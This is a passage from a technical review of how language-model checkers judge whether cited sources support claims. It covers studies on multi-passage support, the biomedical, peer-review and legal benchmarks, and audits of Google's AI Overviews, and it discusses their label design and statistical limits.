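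A model judge without specific instructions also tends to treat a fact that the evidence doesn't mention as one that the evidence refutes, according to *LLMpedia* (2026). The prompt used in that study therefore requires an explicit conflicting statement before the judge may answer "refuted". The mistake doesn't affect a checker that only flags unsupported citations, since it should flag both cases. It does matter to an editor, who might delete a claim that the source contradicts but look for another source for a claim that it doesn't mention.

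### Planted errors and natural ones

Errors that researchers plant may not resemble the ones AI systems make. Li and colleagues studied natural cases by reading 321 of GPT-3.5's wrong verdicts on AttributionBench, along with its explanations. For most of the datasets they sampled equal numbers of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so the figures describe the causes of errors but not how often each of these two kinds occurs.

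They attributed 66% of the errors to mishandled details. Within this group, GPT-3.5 had overlooked a detail of the claim in 43% of the wrong acceptances and had inferred too much from the passage in 41%. In the wrong rejections, it had missed or misread a detail of the passage in 46% of cases and had failed to draw a reasonable inference or summarise in 39%. This is one of the wrong acceptances, with the passage condensed:

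- Passage: He seems to have been a Party leader who fell out of favor.
- Claim: He was once an important member of the Party but became a traitor.

Here the checker has to judge whether falling out of favour amounts to treason, rather than spot a single wrong word or number. Edits that swap a date or insert "not" don't test that kind of judgment. Li and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 to check every detail, but accuracy barely improved because the new prompts mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

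Aarnes and Setty's 2026 study tested whether skill at catching planted errors carries over to natural text. They trained Qwen3-8B on claims with altered numbers, which raised the share of such claims it caught from 63% to 98%. But on the real Wikipedia revisions in VitaminC, its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%, and the share of pairs in which it was right about both passages fell from 84% to 54%.

The trained model had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were close. That was enough to catch the planted errors, which moved the claim's number away from the one in the evidence. But the model also accepted $24.9 million as support for a claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million". Training on VitaminC instead raised accuracy on VitaminC to 98%, but accuracy on the original and altered claims from the first dataset was only 81%. A model trained on both kinds of data reached 98%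 on each.

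## Claims that rest on several passages

Most of the tests so far put one claim beside one passage. Some claims need two passages, neither of which supports the claim alone. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* with an invented company. Here is a simpler version of their example:

- Passage A: Mira founded Acme.
- Passage B: Mira was born in France.
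- Claim: The founder of Acme was born in France.

Passage A gives no birthplace, and passage B doesn't mention Acme. Together they establish the claim, provided that both refer to the same Mira.

### Why the best single passage is not enough

AutoAIS and SummaC compare a claim with each piece of source text separately and keep the highest score. Even a perfect entailment model might score the Acme claim at 0.02 against passage A and 0.01 against passage B. Both scores would be correct, but the claim would get 0.02 and fail.

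Splitting a claim helps only if its parts are independent. The judge prompt in *Dr.Credit* (2026) gives the example of a company that "launched in 2024 and raised $10 million", with a separate source for each fact. A checker can split that claim and match each half to its source. It can't do the same with the Acme claim, because the claim doesn't state that Mira founded Acme, which is the fact that links the two passages.

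*Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) introduced a dataset for inference from several premises and reported that majority voting could not solve the task. The fact-checking system described in *Team Papelo* (2019) still accepted a claim if any one sentence supported it, and its training data left out claims that needed several sentences.

The same assumption can persist in newer systems. The judge that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads all the passages together. But a program then overturns a "supported" verdict unless the judge has also marked at least one individual passage as supporting the claim. A strict judge would mark neither Acme passage that way. In one test, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims, although the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge gave that answer for 15 of those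 33, and the program overturned a definite verdict on the other 18. The program applies four rules, so joint support may explain only some of those 18.

### What joining the passages costs

ALCE avoids the problem by joining all the cited passages before it tests for full support. But the joined text is longer and contains more irrelevant material. It can also pass the test when some of the citations are useless, so ALCE separately tests removing one citation at a time.

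Similarly, when all the citations come at the end of a sentence, a reader can't tell which source is supposed to support which part. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) found this placement in 47 of 58 multi-citation sentences written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15 of 21 written by Gemini 3 Pro.

A judge given all the passages may also fill a gap in the evidence from memory. The prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) allows passages to support a claim together but instructs the judge not to "infer missing premises".

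*InsightRAG* (2026) has its judge compare each claim with one paper at a time, and counts both full and partial support as "supported". A claim that needs two papers can therefore pass, but a claim that exaggerates its only source can also pass, because the prompt classes exaggeration as partial support.

### CAQA and its four types of reasoning

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a large test of joint support, called CAQA, in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* Each of its 161,174 examples has a question, an answer and one or more citations. The four possible verdicts are supportive, partially supportive, contradictory and irrelevant. The examples also fall into four types of reasoning:

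- **Single:** one citation supports the answer.
- **Union:** each citation supplies an independent fact, such as one of the two universities that a politician attended.
- **Intersection:** the citations give facts about the same thing, such as two computers with the same designer.
- **Concatenation:** the citations form a chain, as in the Acme example. One states that Mohammad Najibullah was president of Afghanistan, and another that its official languages are Pashto and Dari. The answer gives the official languages of Najibullah's country.

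The labels come from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as linked pairs, such as Najibullah and Afghanistan. A program finds the facts that lead to each answer, which become a supportive example. For the other labels, it deletes some of the facts (partially supportive), replaces the answer with something else of the same kind (contradictory), or substitutes largely unrelated facts (irrelevant). ChatGPT then turns the facts into prose.

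The table shows the share of correct verdicts for each type of reasoning and the F1 score for detecting partial support. The prompts for the first three models included one example of each verdict.

| Checker | Single | Union | Intersection | Concatenation | F1, partial support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.5% | 55.9% | 47.3% | 49.2% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 52.9% | 44.9% | 55.9% | 0.51 |
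| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 58.9% | 63.2% | 63.8% | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on CAQA | 95.6% | 94.1% | 93.7% | 85.2% | 0.92 |

The two GPT models did much worse when an answer needed several citations, but Llama did not. The comparison should also favour answers with single citations, because the program deletes nothing when an answer rests on one fact, so those examples should never have the partial label. Prompted models did worst on that label, often accepting partial support as full.

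### What the synthetic labels leave uncertain

Three of the researchers labelled 398 examples by hand and agreed well (Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several judges, was 0.78). They kept only the unanimous labels. The checkers' scores against these labels had a correlation of 0.97 with their scores against the automatic labels, so the checkers rank similarly on both sets. The correlation doesn't measure how many automatic labels are wrong.

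Some of the published examples are questionable. In the intersection example, the answer says Steve Jobs designed the Macintosh 128K and the NeXT computer, but the first citation names Jerry Manock as the Macintosh's designer. The program creates union examples by looking for other entries with the same name, and one illustration combines the birthplaces of two different men called Rick Scott. A checker of the Acme claim has to avoid combining facts about different entities that share a name.

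Partial support is also hard to define for a chain. If the fact about Najibullah is missing, the remaining citation gives only the languages of Afghanistan. CAQA labels this partial support, but a reader who doesn't know Najibullah's country might call it irrelevant. The human annotators often confused these two labels.

High scores on CAQA did not carry over to real answers. A Vicuna model fine-tuned on CAQA scored 93% there but only 38% on 215 hand-labelled examples based on ALCE, barely ahead of AttrScore's 36%. This may be partly because most CAQA citations are only about 25 tokens long.

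The fine-tuned models may also have learned to recognise the types of example without learning to tell which facts are supported. In 200 partially supported answers, people found support for 58% of the individual facts. GPT-4 found support for 84%, and three fine-tuned models for 18% or 19%.

### Newer models and combined evidence

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *When Verification Fails*. They altered scientific claims so that the evidence still supported the most prominent part, but combining several pieces of it revealed a contradiction. All the evidence for a claim came from one source, such as two sentences in a clinical trial report. The table gives results for the trial reports, with about 200 claims of each kind, altered or ordinary.

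| Model | Ordinary false claims rejected | False claims that require combining evidence, rejected | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% | 88.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.6% | 73.9% | 86.1% |

The drop was larger on claims about charts, where Gemini's rejection rate fell from 87.3% to 60.6%. With stricter instructions, Gemini rejected more false claims and accepted fewer true ones, which brought its results closer to Claude's. The two models therefore seem to differ mostly in strictness.

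Smaller open models struggle to combine facts even when they are given no irrelevant text. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) gave five of these models exactly the evidence needed for claims in HoVer, a Wikipedia dataset. The models were right about only 61% to 65% of the claims, at most 10 percentage points better than with no evidence. On FEVEROUS, another Wikipedia dataset, they were right about 76% to 82%.

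### Long sources

Long sources add a separate difficulty because a checker must find the relevant passages before combining them. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) gave its checker passages of 1 to 20 sentences. Accuracy was lower with fewer than five sentences, peaked at 94.3% with 15, and then dipped slightly. Cutting passages short can also distort an evaluation. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* had to correct its first set of claim verdicts because its judge had been given truncated evidence.

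Accuracy can also depend on where the evidence appears. Bernardelle and colleagues placed evidence at different points in irrelevant text about llamas. When the evidence for FEVEROUS claims came first, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was about 83% or 84% at every text length. When the evidence came 70% of the way through, accuracy was 83% in a text of about 2,000 tokens but 64% in one of about 8,000. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive to position. Real web pages may be harder, because their irrelevant parts are often about the same subject as the claim.

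Poor evidence can make a model less accurate than it would be with none. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 correctly labelled 87.3% of 63 real-world claims when given evidence chosen by annotators, 81.0% when given no evidence, and 38.1% when given passages from a keyword search. The labels record whether each claim is true, not whether the passages support it, so part of the drop may be correct behaviour for a citation checker.

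### How much text a citation should cover

In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four open models answer 585 questions about long documents. The models cited blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and a model judge scored the citations. The researchers compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text in total.

Citation F1, which combines recall and precision, was highest with blocks of four or eight sentences in 12 of 16 comparisons. For statements by Llama 3.3 70B that cited 8 to 15 sentences, the score rose from 0.37 with single sentences to 0.67 with blocks of eight. In one example, the model cited the sentence that named a medieval count but missed the neighbouring sentences about his family relationship, which the claim depended on. The best block size also varied by task, with Llama doing best with four sentences on questions that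 combined facts from several Wikipedia articles and with 16 on summaries of government reports.

The design probably exaggerates the advantage of larger blocks. A block counts as precise if any of it is relevant, so larger blocks get higher precision scores. Wang and colleagues reply that recall, which this rule doesn't affect, fell at the largest size in 14 of 16 comparisons. But a model that cites 16 to 31 sentences in total can cite only one block of 16, which can't cover two distant passages. The statements may also differ in difficulty. One that needs ten separate sentences is probably harder to support than one that needs a single block of eight.

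Larger blocks are also harder to judge. The judge and human annotators agreed less often on whether the citations fully supported a statement, with kappa falling from 0.71 for blocks of one or two sentences to 0.56 for blocks of 16 or 32. The annotators felt that they often had to read beyond very short citations, and that with very long ones they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part. Wang and colleagues did not measure how long people took.

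### Claims that no passage states

Some claims say more than their cited sources support, even taken together. Suppose an AI system writes that "most trials found that the drug lowers blood pressure" and cites three trials that did. The citations support the result of each trial, but whether the three are "most" depends on how many other trials there were. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a summariser that merges matching facts from different documents, so one citation can list several sources. This makes agreement easier to see, but only among the documents the system has.

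*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems verify claims about scientific consensus. The correct verdicts came from databases that experts maintain. On 406 claims about molecular biology, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched 60.3% of the verdicts when given one abstract chosen by experts, and 52.2% when given five abstracts from a search. A system that used the same model but searched repeatedly and recorded its findings matched about 78%.

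Claude may have read many of the abstracts correctly and still disagreed with the database, because one paper can report a result that the field later rejects. The standard for consensus also varied. A supported claim needed at least two publications for one database and at least five agreeing papers for another.

Comparisons can depend on an unstated premise. If one trial reports a drop of 6 mmHg with drug A and another reports 4 mmHg with drug B, the reports support the claim that the first trial found a larger drop, but they support "drug A works better" only if the patients, doses and methods were similar enough to compare.

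Support for a claim of absence depends on whether the source is complete. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. A full index of the conference without the phrase justifies the answer "no", but the top 20 search results or a full index of only the main track would not.

One test used 2,500 pairs of examples, with each pair differing only in how complete the evidence was. With a basic prompt, the models wrongly answered "no" from inadequate evidence in 37% of cases for Qwen3.5-9B, 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76% for Gemma-4-12B. Explicit rules and step-by-step reasoning lowered these rates to 28%, 12% and 25%. But when only the type of source implied that a list was incomplete, the models still recognised this at most 22% of the time. A rule that a source's silence never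 counts as evidence would prevent these errors, but would also rule out sound conclusions from complete lists.

### Human judgment and explicit chains

For these claims, "support" is well defined only after someone has decided which studies count, whether they are comparable and whether the search was complete. This is the main argument for human judgment, since the answers often depend on knowledge of the field that isn't in the cited passages. A checker can at least recognise when those answers are missing. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a claim that earlier methods had not separately tested a certain idea. The available evidence was four abstracts, which didn't establish everything the studies had tested, and the human and automated assessments both marked the claim "unverifiable". But a person without the relevant expertise may do little better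 than a program. The CAQA annotators, for example, sometimes relied on shared keywords when they didn't know the subject.

The alternative is to require an explicit chain of reasoning with a source for each step. Liu and colleagues found some support for this when they gave models extra notes about the evidence. Notes on how the facts fitted together helped consistently, while a list of the separate facts did not. With the full chain, the models rejected nearly all the altered claims about trial reports and tables. But the researchers had derived these chains from the original, correct claims, and the full versions included the conclusion that exposed the error.

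Models do worse when they have to build the chain themselves. One of the systems that Pavlíček and colleagues tested had to find a quotation naming Acme's founder before it could search for the founder's birthplace. Its accuracy was 14 to 23 points lower than that of a single search, partly because it failed to finish on 58 of 293 claims. The model was small, so a stronger one might complete more chains.

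Hu and colleagues tried a simpler approach, in which a model split each answer into facts, judged each fact separately and combined the verdicts. Accuracy on chained claims rose from 58% to 74% for Qwen2.5 72B but only from 59% to 60% for GPT-4o. The published scores are consistent with a sample of only about 48 such claims, so even the larger gain is uncertain.

An explicit chain of reasoning makes checking easier for a person, because each step is a claim they can compare with one passage. For "most trials found that the drug lowers blood pressure", one step is that the list of trials is complete. If no source establishes that, a person has to judge whether the search was thorough enough.

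## Tests on scientific, medical and legal claims

Anyone can check whether a news page gives an average petrol price, but checking a sentence about gene knockouts against the paper it cites takes training, which most of the annotators described so far lacked. Specialist text is also harder for an automated checker to process, and fewer people are qualified to verify the results.

### What makes specialist sources hard

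In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined the mistakes an early checker made on biomedical claims. The table summarizes five of their examples.

| Difficulty | Passage | Claim | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Rapamycin extended the life span of adult Drosophila. | Rapamycin slows ageing in fruit flies. | Supported |
| Direction | Suppressing 6PGD increased fat production. | Inhibiting glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase impairs fat production. | Refuted |
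| Statistics | Bariatric surgery was associated with resolution of diabetes (hazard ratio 9.29, 95% interval 6.84 to 12.62). | Bariatric surgery improves resolution of diabetes. | Supported |
| Cause and effect | Removing the protein MVP inhibited tumour progression. | MVP decreases tumour aggression. | Refuted |
| Context | Children in the intervention group developed at least as well as the control group. | Low-fat diets harm infants' development. | Refuted |

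In the third example, a hazard ratio above 1 means that diabetes resolved at a higher rate after surgery. The interval matters as much as the ratio, because if it had run from 0.8 to 12, the data would have been compatible with no benefit.

Even these examples are open to dispute. The surgery passage reports an association, but the claim is that surgery "improves" the outcome. 6PGD normally stands for a different enzyme from the one in the claim, so a biochemist might answer that the passage doesn't address the claim.

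It can also be difficult to establish what a source covers. The blood-pressure trial from the earlier examples enrolled adults, so it doesn't support a claim about patients of all ages. A table in the trial report might show a fall of 6 mmHg with the drug and 4 mmHg with a placebo, and a checker that loses the column headings can't work out that the drug accounts for only 2 mmHg. The abstract might omit side effects that the full paper reports, so a checker that reads only the abstract would find no support for a correct claim about them. In law, a Californian ruling on tenants' deposits can support a claim about California but not the same claim about Texas, even if the wording matches.

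### SciFact

Wadden and colleagues built SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 biomedical claims to check against research abstracts. The claims come from real citations. Annotators saw a sentence in which one paper cites another and rewrote it as up to three claims about single findings, without seeing the cited abstract. An expert then wrote negated versions of some claims, avoiding giveaway words such as "not". Other annotators compared each claim with the cited abstract and chose one of three labels:

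- **Supports** (556 claims)
- **Refutes** (337 claims)
- **NoInfo**, if the abstract doesn't settle the claim (516 claims)

For the first two labels, annotators also had to mark a rationale, a minimal set of sentences that justifies the verdict. Most annotators were life sciences students. A second person labelled 232 of the pairs, and agreement was 0.75 (kappa). There is no label for partial support because each claim is supposed to contain only one finding.

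The annotators found evidence in only 63% of the cited abstracts. Some of the remaining citations may have been poor, but others probably referred correctly to something in the full paper. A checker that reads only abstracts will flag both. Wadden and colleagues used abstracts anyway, partly because annotators in earlier projects had often disagreed when they worked with full papers.

Training on text from the field helped, though not only by teaching vocabulary. When given the correct evidence sentences, a RoBERTa model labelled 67.6% of claims correctly after training on general Wikipedia claims, 75.7% after training on SciFact and 81.9% after training on both. The model seems to have learned general relations such as "is associated with" from the Wikipedia claims. SciFact made the bigger difference to finding the evidence, raising F1 from 48 to 72, mostly because the model learned to pick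 out sentences with scientific terms.

*MultiVerS* (2021) suggested that deciding whether an abstract supports or refutes a claim might be nearly "solved". This applied only to claims that state a single finding, abstracts already known to contain evidence, and models trained on about 1,000 labelled claims from the same field. Ordinary citations don't reliably meet any of these conditions.

### Domain-tuned and general checkers

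*Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (Kumar, 2026) compared small models fine-tuned on biomedical claims with general models given only instructions. It tested them on SciFact and on HealthVer, a set of claims drawn from real health questions. The fine-tuned models were trained on 1,008 examples, except in the last row. BioLinkBERT is a small model originally trained on biomedical papers. Scores are macro-F1 over the three labels.

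| Checker | SciFact | HealthVer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 42.4 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned on SciFact | 88.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned on HealthVer | 69.3 | 65.2 |
| BioLinkBERT, tuned on SciFact | 87.5 | 31.5 |
| BioLinkBERT, tuned on all 10,590 HealthVer examples | 60.8 | 81.9 |

Mistral's small lead over GPT-4o on SciFact could easily be chance (p = 0.46). The lead also depended on the NoInfo claims, which all had an empty evidence field. The tuned models could identify that label from the empty field alone, and all of them scored 100% on it. On the other two labels, GPT-4o averaged about 87 and Mistral about 83.

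The empty fields result from how the input was prepared, although Kumar attributes the shortcut to SciFact itself. When a claim had no evidence, Wadden and colleagues gave their model the most similar sentences from the cited abstract instead of leaving the field empty.

On HealthVer, where the evidence is always present but often inconclusive, tuning gave models an advantage. The tuned Mistral beat GPT-4o by 12 points, and with ten times as much data, BioLinkBERT reached 81.9. The tuned models lost this advantage on the other dataset, although both datasets are biomedical. The financial version of MiniCheck had the same problem. Tuning apparently teaches a model something about the field, but also how one project's annotators choose between labels.

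Tuned models still made basic mistakes. One claim was that male prisoners were ten times as likely as female prisoners to harm themselves, when the evidence showed the reverse. GPT-4o detected the reversal, but the tuned Mistral missed it, apparently because it matched the words "ten times". GPT-4o typically erred by using its own knowledge. For example, it marked "Statins increase blood cholesterol" as refuted when it had no evidence to read.

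Strong general models can probably now read biomedical text at least as well as small specialised ones. In the tests by Liu, Rao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 judged most claims about clinical trial reports correctly without any medical tuning. GPT-5 did badly in Kumar's tests, partly because it recognised only 8.8% of the supported HealthVer claims, but Kumar ran it with minimal reasoning and tested no newer frontier model. A tuned model may still reproduce a particular set of labels better, and it is much cheaper to run, at about $0.03 per thousand claims compared with $1.30 for GPT-4o. That makes tuning attractive to someone who has 1,000 labelled examples of the exact material they need to check.

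### Peerify and its two sets of labels

In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on 800 statements that peer reviewers made about AI papers, such as a complaint that a paper lacks a certain experiment. The checkers had to judge whether the full manuscript supported each statement, with possible verdicts of supported, partially supported, not supported and not determined.

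On 300 of the claims, automated labels matched the consensus of two human annotators 90.3% of the time (kappa 0.87). This seems to conflict with the finding that no checker scored above 0.38 on the same claims.

The second score is accuracy, which counts only exact matches among the four labels. Random guessing would score 25%. Answering "partially supported" every time would score 36%, because the annotators gave that label to 107 of the 300 claims. Given the whole manuscript, the best checker, Qwen3-8B, scored 37.7%, and the other four scored between 25.6% and 31.7%.

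Both results can be true because the labels and the checkers' verdicts rest on different evidence. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the automated labels from the authors' replies to the reviewers, without access to the manuscript. If the authors conceded a point, the label was "supported". The checkers were given the manuscript but not the replies. Suppose a reviewer writes that a method is expensive to train and the authors admit it, but the paper doesn't mention the cost. A checker that answers "not determined" is correct about the paper but is marked wrong because the label is "supported".

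The "automated" labels are also partly human work, because the two models disagreed on 40% of the 800 claims and a person settled each of those.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues made a second set of labels for the same claims in the same way, but from the manuscripts. The two sets agree on only 21.9% of claims. Given their label frequencies, they would agree on about 20% by chance, so an author's reply gives almost no indication of what a reader of the manuscript would decide. (One caption attributes the 90.3% to the manuscript-based labels, which can't be right because they include only 93 "partially supported" labels in total and the audited sample has 117.) The ceiling of 0.38 is therefore weak evidence of how well the checkers read papers.

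The manuscript-based labels are a fairer test, but the checkers did poorly on those too. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 44.2% with the full paper and up to 51.4% with retrieved passages. A checker that always answered "not determined" would score 45%. All five checkers were small or low-cost models, so stronger ones might do better.

The checkers did much better on 500 statements taken from the papers, so every statement was supported. o4-mini accepted 86.6% when it read the whole paper, 90.4% with the best retrieval method and 98.8% when it received the exact paragraph. The researchers also read 150 wrong rejections by the five checkers. In 55%, the checker had found the right passage but rejected the statement because some detail, such as an exact count, was missing. In another 36%, the search had not found the right passage.

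### SourceCheckup and medical answers

Kevin Wu, Eric Wu, Daniel Ho and James Zou of Stanford built SourceCheckup to test whether chatbots' medical answers are backed by the sources they cite. They published it in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Their earlier account, Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), describes a pipeline with four steps:

1. It generates medical questions from three kinds of text: Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for physicians, and posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.
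2. The chatbot under test answers each question and lists its sources.
3. The pipeline splits the answer into single statements.
4. GPT-4 compares each statement with the sources. A statement passes if at least one source in the answer supports it.

To test the last step, physicians reviewed hundreds of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was as accurate as a physician, because a consensus is easier to match than one person's judgment. *MedCite* (2025), another system for evaluating medical citations, also reports good correlation with the judgments of professional experts.

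The researchers ran the pipeline on five models with 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Four of the models often cited web addresses that didn't work. The fifth, GPT-4 with web search, avoided that problem, but about 30% of its statements had no support in any source it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Only about 10% of Gemini Pro's answers were fully supported. GPT-4 with search did worst on the questions from Reddit, where 30% of its answers were fully supported. These models date from early 2024, so the rates don't describe current models.

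Some errors take more subject knowledge to detect than others. GPT-4 wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the cited source had concluded the opposite. It also recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The source cited for that claim discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. A reader who doesn't know the equipment could easily think the source supports the claim.

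A medical claim may be unsuitable for the person reading it even if the cited source supports it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats suitability as a separate question that depends on the study's design, age and population. SourceCheckup's support check doesn't assess suitability.

### Reports of models citing the wrong papers

A preprint by Shin, Lee and colleagues, reported in September 2026, found that several current models cited the wrong medical papers (summarised in Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 270 cardiology reviews with web search switched on, and the researchers compared all 8,050 references with PubMed, the main index of medical papers. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's.

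Yesil Science's figures mostly measure wrong identifiers, although it describes the problem as real papers cited for claims they do not contain. In 77% of the faulty references, the PubMed number was valid but belonged to a different article, so the intended paper may still support the claim. Only 0.6% of the faults were outright inventions.

Shin and colleagues also tested an automated check on 270 references that experts had judged. It caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones and wrongly flagged about 3 of the 208 good ones. It did far better than any support checker in this section, probably because comparing a number, a title and an author list with a database record requires little interpretation.

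### GANDR and legal answers

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers legal questions and attaches an audit to each answer. One copy of a language model drafts the answer from retrieved legal texts. Another copy, which can't see the first one's reasoning, splits the draft into claims and compares each with its cited text. It marks each claim as supported, partially supported, unsupported or miscited (citing the wrong rule).

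Two annotators with legal training labelled 148 of these claims without seeing the audit's verdicts. They agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.85), and the researchers used the 131 claims on which both had chosen the same label. Treating every verdict except "supported" as a flag, the audit had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.88. These figures imply the following counts:

| | Problem, according to annotators | Supported, according to annotators |
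|---|---|---|
| Audit flagged | 77 | 19 |
| Audit passed | 11 | 24 |

The audit caught 88% of the problem claims but also flagged 44% of the supported ones. Its F1 score was 0.84, compared with 0.80 for a program that flags every claim in the same sample.

The way the claims were sampled makes the rates hard to apply elsewhere. Qian and colleagues drew 37 claims for each of the audit's four verdicts, so three quarters of the sample was flagged claims. Of the 35 claims that the audit had passed, 11 were bad. Suppose that in ordinary use the audit passes 80% of claims and is wrong about the same share of passes and flags as in this sample. Out of 1,000 claims, it would flag 160 bad ones and pass about 250, for a recall of 0.39. Its false alarm rate would fall to about 7%. Thirty-five claims are too few for a firm estimate, but the reported recall of 0.88 clearly depends on drawing equal numbers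 of claims for each verdict.

Recall may also be overstated because the annotators judged only the claims that the audit had split off, so the test couldn't count any that the splitter had dropped. Both annotators were collaborators on the project, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators may have shared the team's expectations.

The audit was much worse at identifying what was wrong with a claim. Its exact verdict matched the annotators' for 46% of claims, with a kappa of 0.28. A lawyer could use a flag as a reason to open the source but shouldn't rely on the label to decide what needs fixing.

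One published audit shows a common difficulty in contract work. The draft stated that an agreement does not address ownership of intellectual property, and cited a clause about revenue sharing. The audit marked the claim as unsupported, which is correct for that clause, but no single clause could show that a topic is missing from the whole agreement.

The test also doesn't cover jurisdiction. GANDR's benchmark consists largely of classification and inference questions, and its search index contains the legal text for each one. Qian and colleagues therefore present the system as a check on citations to supplied texts and don't claim that it can do open-ended legal research. In such research, a lawyer would also have to establish whether the cited court's rulings apply to the case.

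## Audits of deployed systems and their dependence on the checker

In an automated audit, researchers send queries to a deployed product, run a checker over the answers and report the share of claims that lack support. People review at most a small sample of the verdicts, so the reported rate combines the product's errors with the checker's. In the 2023 audit of search engines, people made every judgment.

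### One in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews

An AI Overview is a summary that Google shows above its search results, with links to the pages it draws on. In November 2026, Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reported that one in nine claims in these summaries lacks support from its sources. The figure comes from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, who ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google answered 7,583 of them with an overview. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, split the overviews into 98,020 claims. It then compared each claim with the full text of all the cited pages that the researchers had downloaded for that overview, and chose one of five labels:

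| Label | Meaning | Share of claims | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page states the claim directly | 84.6% | Supported |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader or less precise terms | 4.4% | Supported |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict | 1.4% | Unsupported |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Unsupported |
| Omitted | No page mentions the claim | 7.0% | Unsupported |

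The three unsupported labels together cover 11.0% of the claims. This figure excludes vague matches. The prompt's example of a vague match is a claim that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera system, paired with a page that mentions only "several hardware upgrades". This claim would fail the AIS standard because the page doesn't mention the camera. Counting vague matches as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4%.

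Missing pages, by contrast, can make the rate of unsupported claims look too high. The researchers didn't download pages from social media and video platforms, which made up about 14% of the links. About 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%. Pages with live data also caused false alarms. Only 48% of climate claims counted as supported, compared with 95% of health claims, mostly because weather pages had changed by the time the crawler reached them.

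Two annotators re-judged 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label. After resolving their disagreements, they agreed with Grok on 98, including all 60 unsupported verdicts. This is good evidence that the unsupported verdicts were right, except perhaps for the 20 omitted claims. The annotators judged each claim against the pages Grok had matched to it, and Grok was instructed to list no pages for omitted claims. If the annotators read nothing further for those 20, their agreement is weak evidence that Grok identified this most common failure correctly.

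The sample is also too small to show much about what Grok missed. One of the 20 "clear" verdicts was wrong, which is consistent with a true error rate from near zero to about 25%. That error may have been only a vague match. But if 5% of all the clear verdicts were given to unsupported claims, the true rate of unsupported claims would be about 15%. Grok also left out about one fact in six when it split the overviews, and nobody checked whether the sources supported those facts.

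### A second audit of the same product

Oumi, an AI startup, audited AI Overviews at the request of the *New York Times* and found that a third of the claims lacked support, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found. Oumi took its queries from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions written by OpenAI. Its checker, HallOumi++, compared the overviews with the text fragments that Google's links highlight, so it could miss support elsewhere on the page. The two audits used different queries, evidence and checkers, so each result could be roughly right for the material it covers.

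The gap nearly disappears when the unit is a whole overview. Every claim passed in 41.9% of the overviews that Xu and colleagues checked. In Oumi's audit, 39% of overviews were fully supported and also answered the question correctly. Xu and colleagues' overviews averaged 13 claims each, so even a low rate of unsupported claims could leave many overviews with at least one. Their result could be reported either as one in nine claims being unsupported or as 58% of overviews containing an unsupported claim.

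An audit's results also depend on how the checker handles conflicting evidence. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the *New York Times* article, describes an overview that dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987. One of its links went to a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. Xu and colleagues' scheme would label this claim ambiguous and count it as unsupported, while a checker that requires only one supporting sentence would count it as supported.

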